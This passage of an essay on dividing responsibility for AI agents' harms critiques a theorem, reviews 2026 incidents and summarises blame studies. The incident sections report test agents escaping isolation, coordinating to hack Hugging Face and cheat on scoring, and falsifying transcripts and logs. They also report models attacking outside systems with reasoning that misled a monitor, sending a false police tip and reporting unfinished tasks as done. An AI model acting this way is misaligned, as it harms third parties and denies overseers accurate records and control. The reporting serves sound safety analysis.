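Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold, 1 − 1/*n*, the Accountability Horizon. Non-Vacuity plays no part in the contradiction.

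The paper illustrates the theorem with an invented trading firm that has ten human traders and compliance officers and eight trading agents. The smallest loop has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. The loop's autonomy starts at 0.621, and the agents then become steadily more autonomous.

| Autonomy of the loop | Most that one member can bear | Most that all three can bear | Left unassigned |
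|---|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | None |
| 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 | None |
| 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 10% |
| 0.784 | 0.216 | 0.648 | 35% |
| 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At 0.621, the three members can only just bear all the responsibility. At 0.700, 10% of it is left unassigned even if each member takes the largest share the axioms allow. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that audits and greater transparency cannot remove this remainder unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

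### Unpredictable agents and probable outcomes

The lemma is the weakest part of the argument. If an AI agent in a loop were fully autonomous, the lemma would require every member to give every outcome of the loop a probability of zero. But being unable to predict an outcome is no reason to give it a probability of zero. Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land, and everyone should still give heads a probability of one half.

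A person may know little about what others will do and still be nearly certain of the result. Each fisherman could foresee that the fish would die without knowing which of his neighbours would overfish. Similarly, if 95% of the sellers in an online market have no licence, a buyer who has no idea which seller her purchasing agent will choose can still be 95% sure that the seller will be unlicensed.

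The lemma even contradicts itself when there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose the three members of the trading loop alone determine whether a market crashes. The lemma then applies both to a crash and to the absence of one. At an autonomy of 0.700, each member could give each outcome a probability of at most 0.3, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The same contradiction arises at any autonomy above one half, and the Accountability Horizon is never below one half, even for a loop of two. So when the members alone determine which of two outcomes occurs, the lemma fails wherever the theorem is supposed to apply.

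The mistake seems to come from treating a limit on information as a limit on probability. An inequality in the paper's appendix more carefully limits a person's probability for the outcome to the outcome's ordinary probability plus an amount that depends on the person's information. The final limit of 1 − *a* leaves out the ordinary probability, which may be high whatever anyone does.

If an outcome is unlikely enough, every member's probability may be as low as the lemma requires, and the rest of the proof then works. But the proof has little to do with autonomy, because any rare accident would leave most of the responsibility unassigned, whether or not it involved an AI agent.

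### Limiting blame by probability

The Foreseeability Bound causes this strange result. If a driver reads a message at the wheel and kills a pedestrian, the chance of this happening on any one trip might have been one in 10,000. Under the Foreseeability Bound, the driver could then bear at most a ten-thousandth of the responsibility. But foreseeability usually depends on whether he should have taken the risk seriously, and he clearly should have.

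Tibebu and Shemtaga support the axiom with the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. This is a good reason to excuse someone who could not have foreseen a harm at all, but not to match the amount of responsibility to the probability of the harm.

They also cite the legal idea of proportional causation, under which a defendant pays in proportion to the probability that its action caused the harm. A court might use it when a worker has fallen ill and nobody can tell whether the employer's chemicals or something else caused the illness. That probability is about what caused a harm that has already happened, whereas the Foreseeability Bound uses the probability, before anyone is hurt, that the harm will happen. In the driver's case, the latter probability was tiny, though he certainly caused the death.

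The Foreseeability Bound can also allow too much responsibility. It allows each fisherman to be held fully responsible, because each was almost sure that the fish would die. Friedenberg and Halpern start from an individual measure, which they then correct for groups. That individual measure gives each fisherman almost no responsibility, because he could hardly have changed the probability that the fish would die. A highly probable harm is foreseeable, but a person who had no way to make it less likely may still have a good excuse.

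Other measures in this field also produce small numbers for unlikely harms, such as the search firm's 0.075, but they avoid a contradiction because they do not require the numbers to add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga limit each share by the probability that a harm will happen, then require the shares to add up to the whole responsibility for a harm that has already happened, so the sum falls short when the harm was improbable.

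### Whether the shares must add up to one

The requirement that shares of responsibility add up to the whole needs its own defence. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a scheme fails if it leaves some responsibility with nobody, and they cite joint and several liability in support. But if the hospital, the provider and a search firm each owe the patients the full amount under that rule, their liabilities add up to three times the loss, even though the patients can collect it only once. The liability is divided into shares that add up to the whole later, when whoever paid tries to recover money from the others.

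Joint and several liability also conflicts with the Foreseeability Bound, because a firm that thought the harm unlikely can still owe the full amount. So the rule is a poor precedent for the axioms as a set, and adopting it is one way to avoid the supposed impossibility.

Tibebu and Shemtaga reply to a different proposal, that the shares be allowed to add up to less than 1. They point out that if a division has to cover only 90% of the responsibility, the threshold for a loop of three rises from 0.667 to 0.700, and more autonomous agents will still exceed it. This is correct if there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, but the example of the assassins gives us reason to doubt that there is.

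According to Friedenberg and Halpern, the philosopher David Cooper had another reason for doubting that a group's responsibility can always be divided. He compared it to the flavour of a good stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, with no ingredient supplying a definite fraction. On this view, a group can be responsible even if no member has a definite share of the responsibility. The comparison fits a bad order that arose because two firms made incompatible assumptions about who would check the licence. It fits less well if one engineer knowingly left out the check, because her own conduct is then enough to justify blaming her.

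Sometimes it is right to leave part of an outcome unassigned. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides only the part of an outcome's probability that the parties could have avoided. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and will crash unless at least one stops. If they brake, the first car has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second has a 0.6 chance. Neither car brakes, so they are certain to crash. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. The cars therefore share responsibility for the avoidable 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is left unassigned.

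Mu and Najib divide the 0.88 with the Shapley value by considering both orders in which the cars could have refused to brake:

- The first car's refusal raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it does not. The average increase is 0.64.
- The second car's refusal raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.2 if the first car brakes, and from 0.6 to 1 if it does not. The average increase is 0.24.

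The first car has the larger share because its brakes would have been more likely to prevent the crash. The remaining 0.12 is due to the weather. Tibebu and Shemtaga would have to call a division like this incomplete, even though no one has escaped responsibility for anything they could have prevented.

This approach also has a drawback. It gives a larger share of the responsibility to whoever had the better means of preventing the harm, so a company might reduce its share by fitting worse brakes. A fair rule would also have to take into account who was responsible for the quality of the brakes.

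### Larger loops and simulated systems

Oddly, the threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. Larger loops can therefore contain agents with greater autonomy and still bear all of the responsibility, because each extra member adds 1 − *a* to the amount the group can bear. At an autonomy of 0.7, three members can bear 0.9 between them, but ten can bear 3.

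According to Thompson's problem of many hands, the more people contribute to a decision, the harder it usually is to hold any of them responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend avoiding small loops between people and agents. A company could follow this advice by routing each decision through seven more people who approve whatever they receive. The shares of responsibility might then add up on paper, but a victim would be no closer to knowing whom to hold responsible.

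The proof also does not establish that responsibility can be fully divided below the threshold. A ceiling on what each member could foresee does not guarantee that anyone foresaw much. If three members each gave the outcome a probability of 1%, the Foreseeability Bound would limit their combined responsibility to 3%, however little autonomy the agents had. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the members' probabilities must add up to at least 1, but they base this on the idea that causes account for the whole outcome rather than deriving it from their model.

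They also ran simulations on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found unassigned responsibility in every system above the threshold and in none below it. As they acknowledge, the simulations check only whether the model is internally consistent. The results do not support the axioms or the lemma, because they calculated the unassigned amount with the theorem's own formula. To apply the model to a real trading firm, someone would first have to measure how autonomous the firm's agents are.

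The impossibility result also depends on assigning responsibility only to individuals with a causal effect of their own. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if Attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They associate this reading with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, which treat responsibility as relational. They suggest that a future theory could assign responsibility to coalitions.

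A weaker claim is enough to cast doubt on the first step of the proof, which excludes everyone outside the loop. The managers set up the loop by connecting the trading agents to the traders. They could have refused to do so, or could have stopped the agents from adapting to the traders' responses. If their decision affected the probability of a crash, Attributability allows them a share of the responsibility. The model leaves them out because it takes the loop as given and covers only what happens inside it.

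### One person who decides

Two other theorems concern whether any single person is responsible, without measuring shares of responsibility. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, under perfect information, a procedure ensures every outcome has an individually responsible party if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the group may choose who decides, but that person then chooses freely among all the options. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that only an elected dictatorship can prevent several people from being responsible for the same outcome.

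Suppose the hospital requires both a buyer and a pharmacist to approve each order, and a person is individually responsible only for what she could have prevented by herself. If a bad order goes through, both are responsible, since either could have stopped it. If both reject a good order and a ward runs out of syringes, neither is responsible, because neither could have placed the order alone. The hospital could avoid both results by letting one named pharmacist decide everything, but it would lose the protection of a second person who might notice that the seller has no licence.

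## Whether limits and records have held in practice

The middle position assumes that agents stay within their limits and that people can tell from records who did what. Putting one named pharmacist in charge of orders achieves little if the purchasing agent can order without her, or if nobody can find out afterwards what it did. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic also disclosed that an agent had sent a false tip to the police.

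| Case | Limit that failed | Who noticed | How long it took | Who accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Isolation from the internet and from one another | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days before OpenAI found that its agents were involved | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's agents break into outside systems in four incidents | Isolation from the internet, which was missing from the start | Anthropic, by searching old records | About seven months for the oldest | Anthropic, as far as repairs go |
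| Anthropic's agent sends a false police tip | Instructions that did not rule out sending forms | Anthropic | 72 days, and nine more before the police knew | Anthropic reported it and promised changes |
| Meta's agent breaks into a company | Isolation from the internet | Not established | Not established | Meta attributed the error to its evaluator |

None of these agents was doing ordinary work. In the break-ins, the companies had told the agents to attack practice targets and had left off safeguards that customers' agents normally have. The cases are good evidence of how limits can fail, but weak evidence of how often a hospital's purchasing agent would exceed its limits.

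### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the company's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It intended each agent to work alone and offline, but it let the agents fetch software packages from an internal store. The agents used the store to leave messages for one another and used flaws in it to reach the internet.

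OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks with no solution. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

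The technical report from OpenAI contains a series of missed chances to stop them:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the store had broken down, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed two days later.
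- On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face by a new route.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's own data.
- On 19 July, another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it found that its own agents were probably the intruders.

The agents used flaws that OpenAI did not know about, so it could not have foreseen exactly how they would break in. But in May one team had seen agents getting round the limits, and on 27 June people who knew about the message board could have stopped the test. By Thompson's reasoning about the oil executive, they could be at fault without having foreseen this particular break-in.

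This is a favourable case for the tool view because OpenAI held all the roles that several firms might share in a delegation chain. It trained the models, built the agents, ran them and set their tasks. Tracing responsibility leads to its decision to run very capable agents with reduced safeguards. But the problem of many hands still arises inside the company, where one team saw the early signs, other staff let the test go on, and the leaders of the July response did not realise how important the message board was.

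OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its own response contributed to it. But the company has also called a lawsuit over the incident "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A company can accept a duty to explain and repair without accepting legal liability.

The middle position has more difficulty with this case, because a limit only works if it depends on something the agent cannot change. The store was supposed to help keep the agents offline, but once they could manipulate it, they used it to get online. Ibrahim and Li's permission system would be just as useless if agents could take over the software that checks permissions.

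People kept the power to stop the agents, but those who had it did not understand the danger. OpenAI has since drawn up clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. After the most serious alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rules give particular people a role responsibility that was unclear in June.

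OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate already knowing what to look for, so the version it had in early July might have done worse.

Supporters of the agent view can cite what the agents wrote as they worked. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it considered this unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and carried on. No person had authorised the second agent to approve an attack. Other agents read the message board and refused to take part, one because the attack was "clearly unethical".

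The agent that hesitated seems to have met only half of List's condition for moral agency, since it judged the step wrong but did not act on that judgment. The refusals are better evidence for the agent view, though an agent might have refused in the same words without understanding why the attack was wrong.

### A detailed record without an owner

Hugging Face had a good record of the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it logged more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, which would normally have taken days. The company knew what the intruder had done, but not which model the intruder used or who was running the model.

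The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents only after OpenAI found login details that the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Without OpenAI's investigation, Hugging Face might have been unable to find the party responsible, like the patients in the case of the abandoned search agent.

Shavit and colleagues' proposal to give every agent an identifier that leads to its user would help only in part. These agents used the login details of real Hugging Face users, so the first name in the record could have been an innocent person's.

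OpenAI's own records were also imperfect. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the false entries as tests that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some other logs, but the investigators did not see them change the original source of the transcripts.

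The agents did only slight damage to the record, but they were looking for ways to do more. Any scheme that assigns responsibility from logs needs to keep those logs out of the agents' reach.

The transcripts were also so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. The record is therefore better evidence of how the attack developed than of what any one agent contributed.

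This matters most on the agent view, because one agent coordinated much of the effort to cheat. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that came from it, directly or through others. If agents could deserve blame, someone would have to divide it between this coordinator and hundreds of followers. On the other two views, that is a question for the engineers, since OpenAI ran all of the agents.

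### One evaluator and three developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found all three within two days of starting its search in July. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

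Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines, which belonged to an outside evaluator called Irregular, were online. In one incident, a model obtained login details and several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful software, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour.

This closely resembles the version of the syringe case in which the provider and the search firms each leave the licence check to the other. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says both sides could have checked the connections beforehand or reviewed the records more thoroughly. So both had control, and neither knew about the mistake but either could have found it. Under Floridi's rule, both firms would be fully responsible, like the cyclists, because each could easily have corrected the situation.

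Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That promise concerns future work and does not settle how much Irregular was to blame or what either firm owed the victims.

Meta responded differently to a similar failure. In August, it confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. A Meta spokesperson attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, 2026). *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (Reuters, 2026) also traces the access to an error by the testing partner. An unnamed source said the model also changed the hacked company's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta promised a full retrospective (Rigsby, *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test*).

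Meta may be right about who made the mistake, but it still chose the evaluator and had its own duties in the test. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask about the company's containment, its monitoring and its rules for reducing safeguards during tests. Irregular also told OpenAI in July about a similar mistake in tests of OpenAI's models.

On the tool view, both the evaluator and the developer can be to blame, but the view doesn't by itself determine their shares. These cases support the middle position, on which a rule should be agreed in advance. Without a public rule, Anthropic and Meta each decided after the harm how to describe their part in it. The agent view adds little to this dispute between the firms, since neither suggested that the model should be held responsible for the break-in instead of the firm.

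### A record that nobody had read

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Serious break-ins therefore seem to have been rare in Anthropic's tests, but the record of one went unrecognised for months.

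In the January incident, the model had accidentally made its task impossible. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, it tried eight times to leave the task, failed, and then attacked an outside machine. People who hold the middle position usually ask whether humans can stop an agent. In this case, the test's designers had not given the agent a working way to stop itself, which is a design fault on the tool view.

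In the September assessment, Anthropic also changed its explanation of the earlier incidents. In July, it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that the systems they were attacking were simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards explanations that let them continue. For the most worrying case, Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript and added stronger signs that the targets were real. The model generally kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

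Anthropic admitted that it had made overly strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. The transcripts still showed what Claude had done, but they were a poor guide to why. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would also have missed the most worrying case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

This is a serious problem for the agent view, because whether an agent deserves blame depends on what it knew and why it acted. Even an apparently good decision is hard to interpret. One model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

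The new explanation affects the tool view less, because people were responsible for the open connection either way. But it could change how much each firm owes under a scheme of shared responsibility. In July, the main fault appeared to lie in a test environment that Anthropic and Irregular had set up together. The September findings give more weight to how Anthropic had trained its models.

### The false police tip

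In the Philadelphia case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page did not describe a suspect.

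Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH notes that the instructions did not rule out sending forms. One could argue that a false murder tip is destructive, but nobody had spelled this out, and a list of forbidden actions does not protect people from harms its writers did not think of.

The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The only safeguard that worked therefore belonged to the police, who had no part in the test. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Both organisations had a record of it, but the police had no reason to connect theirs with an AI agent, and Anthropic took more than two months to find its own. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

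Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the effects of this and similar cases minimal. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The company has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

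The tool view handles this case well. Anyone who lets an agent carry out invented tasks on real websites should expect it to submit a form eventually, so Anthropic is responsible. On the agent view, the important question is whether the agent lied. Anthropic thinks it was producing example text and not trying to deceive anyone, but the September assessment is a reason to be cautious about such readings.

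On the middle position, a more precise instruction would have helped, but perhaps not enough. In another test, Anthropic told the same model to stop before submitting a form. The model submitted it several times because it predicted that another confirmation page would follow. If the software that sends forms had blocked the submission, the result would not have depended on the model's prediction of which page came last.

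Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more reliable kind of limit. New software detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This would work better against the break-ins than against the police tip, because the agent that sent the tip was supposed to be working on web pages, so its internet access may not have counted as unexpected.

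### Agents among strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) studied agents that were closer to everyday assistants. They had their own email accounts, lasting memory, and access to a chat service and files, and they could run commands on a computer. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tested them in a live laboratory, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The paper presents 11 case studies of what went wrong.

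Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information and took destructive actions, including deleting a mail server. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. An investigator who relied on the agent's report would therefore have had a false record, even if nobody had tampered with the logs.

The paper concludes that responsibility in such systems can be neither clearly assigned nor enforced. Several people may share the blame for the mail server, but identifying them would not give anyone a way to hold them accountable, nor would it stop the agent from obeying another stranger.

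The 11 case studies show that an ordinary conversation can be enough to make an agent act in ways its owner does not want. The researchers were looking for failures, so the studies don't measure how common they are. Holders of the tool view can accept that a conversation can have this effect and still deny that there is a responsibility gap. On the agent view, the false reports look like the clerk's false licence record, but again it is unclear whether the agents understood that the reports were false.

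These agents worked without a scheme of narrow permissions and agreed liability like the one Tomašev and colleagues propose. The study is evidence that such a scheme is needed, but it did not test whether one would work, so the finding weakens the middle position less than it first appears to.

### Finding the mistake in a log

Even an honest and complete record may be too long for a person to search, so researchers have tried to build software that reads the log of a failed task and finds the agent and step that caused the failure. Much of this work uses Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that it contains 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from one built by hand. Human experts agreed on which agent and step caused the failure in each log.

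*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual scores for failure attribution methods. Step accuracy measures how often a method finds the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Agent accuracy measures only how often it names the agent that made this error, which is easier because one agent may take many steps. The best results Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 were 53.5% for agent accuracy and 14.2% for step accuracy.

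Methods have improved since then, but the step is still much harder to find. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), published in October, presents a method that follows errors from one step to the next. It has the best step accuracy of the methods compared on both parts of Who&When. Even so, step accuracy was markedly lower than agent accuracy across all the methods. One variant in the tests, in which a language model screened the log directly, had these results:

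| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | 53% | 19% |
| Automatically generated systems | 42% | 29% |

*DeFA* (2026) used three language models to test an older method that examines a log one step at a time. The method identified the right agent in 41–47% of cases and the right step in 22–27%, and it came within three steps about 60% of the time. Software like this could help an engineer decide where to start reading a log, but it would be a poor basis for charging a search firm for a failure.

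The middle position does not always require knowing which agent failed, since the hospital does not need to know this under either Tomašev and colleagues' chain of contracts or Floridi's default. But the provider needs to find the mistake to recover the money from the right firm, and anyone who wants to correct the system needs to find it too.

On the tool view, people who find the step where the mistake occurred may still be unable to tell from the log who should have prevented it. On the agent view, a high score would mean that the agent that made the mistake had been correctly identified, but it would not establish whether that agent was fit to be blamed.

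A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each began as a successful run into which an error was inserted, and was kept only if it then failed. The dataset therefore does not rely on experts' opinions about what caused a failure. *BLADE* (2026) uses it for a more realistic test, in which the software sees the log but not the correct answer to the agents' task.

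Inserting errors gives good evidence that a particular mistake made the difference between success and failure. But this is the everyday test for a cause, and it has the weakness shown by the two listings in the syringe case. Software trained on such examples might well identify the missed licence check and clear both search firms.

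## Whether sharing responsibility weakens it

Investigators can find the faulty step in a log and still not know whom people will blame for it or how careful anyone was beforehand. Critics of distributed responsibility say that when many people share responsibility, none of them feels responsible.

This complaint contains two worries. One is that, before any harm occurs, the agent provider may check sellers less thoroughly because it expects the search firms to check them too. The other is that, after a harm, blame may fall on whoever is nearest to the harm and least able to pass the blame on. With the syringes, that would probably be the buyer.

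A remedy for one worry can make the other worse. If the hospital holds one named pharmacist responsible for every order, she has a strong reason to be careful, but she may be blamed for faults in software she cannot inspect.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had limited control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails. Blaming that person protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

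Elish's main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots suddenly had control of the plane, without the protections that normally prevent a stall (when a plane flies too slowly and at too steep an angle to stay up). One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel the other's movements through the controls, and at one point one of them pushed forward while the other pulled back.

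The angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right move, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

French investigators cited poor training and the plane's feedback to the crew, as well as the pilots' responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. One report that Elish quotes did not mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

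Elish argues that the rules of aviation encourage this kind of blame. American regulations have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If it hands over a plane in trouble with that much time, it has worked correctly, and only the pilot can be at fault. Matthias's rule about manuals would give the same unfair result, because it holds the operator responsible as long as the machine works as specified.

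Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators had not yet reported that the car's emergency braking was off.

Not every operator becomes a crumple zone. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Its operators could not see that it had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely right after a highly publicised accident. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they are good evidence that the pattern exists, but they do not show how common it is.

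Blame can also move again later. In 2023, a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. In May 2026, an appeals court convicted both and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies plan to appeal.

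The ruling came 17 years after the crash, and the maximum fine was only €225,000 for each company. The word "solely" seems to overstate the companies' responsibility, since the official investigation had found that pilot error contributed.

### How much the AI decided

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses and, separately, how much it was to blame.

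In the basic version, which 50 people read, a user asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and it decides by itself to hack a bank. The AI's average causal rating was 80 and the user's was 42. The next study varied how much the AI decided. The paper's figures for this study do not quite match, since it reports recruiting 159 people but analysing 162. The average causal ratings were:

| Who decided what | User | AI |
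|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose to hack the bank | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 |

The large change came when the AI chose the means, as a purchasing agent does when it picks a seller. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. In that version, the user had only told the AI that he hoped to raise money for a political campaign. It is hard to see what he did wrong, yet his average blame rating was 49, about the same as that of the user who had asked for quick money.

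Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles for another 160 participants, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. People judged a human hacker more harshly than an AI hacker for the same act. The average blame rating was 87 for a human and 47 for an AI when the hacker was ordered to hack, and 94 and 74 when the hacker had received only the vague request for money. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse. On the tool view, an AI deserves no blame, so the difference should be even larger.

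A further study, also with 160 participants, added the developer. In the version where the AI chose to hack the bank, the developer had not done enough security testing, and the user had gone shopping and left the agent unsupervised. Participants blamed the user less than when the developer was not mentioned, even though he had been more careless. His blame rating fell from 50 to 36, and his causal rating fell from 51 to 38. The AI's ratings hardly changed, and the developer received 82 on both scales.

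That comparison is between groups recruited for different studies, and the drop in the user's ratings is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. The developer's involvement also didn't lower the user's causal rating when the user had ordered the hacking himself. In that version, the developer released the AI knowing it could suggest attacks on banks, but the user's rating was 86, slightly higher than before.

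The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When the AI chose to hack the bank, people gave the tool a causal rating of 78 and the model 69. This is an odd result for anyone who wants to divide responsibility between a model developer and an agent provider, because the model planned the crime and directed the tool. People seem to have given more weight to the part closest to the harm.

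The user's causal rating in this study was 25, about half his rating when the AI was a single system, even though his conduct was the same in both versions. If the result holds up, a company could reduce the blame on a careless deployer just by describing its agent as a collection of parts.

### Working beside an AI

Readers of the hacking stories know who did what. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested cases in which nobody knows who made the mistake. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that had, for example, discriminated against loan applicants. In some versions both members were human, and in others one was an AI.

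People held a human more responsible when the human's partner was an AI than when it was another person. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. It appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human. In one study, they gave themselves 56 points when paired with an AI and 45 when paired with another person. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human partner, which statistically accounted for the effect.

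This counts against the idea that people who work with machines feel less responsible. But it supports Elish's concern, because the participants took on extra responsibility without evidence that they had done anything wrong. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analysis beforehand. The participants also only imagined a mistake at a bank, which is different from having made one.

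Differences in what participants knew may explain why these results seem to conflict with Carro and Lagnado's, in which the AI often received more blame than the user. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew that the AI had chosen a crime. When people lack such information, they appear to assume that the human was in charge.

### Blame that the AI cannot carry

If people blame an AI that cannot pay or be punished, someone else may have to bear its share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Each juror divided fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault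 again without it.

Three jurors who began with identical answers about the manuscript show what could happen next.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror who raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror who moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

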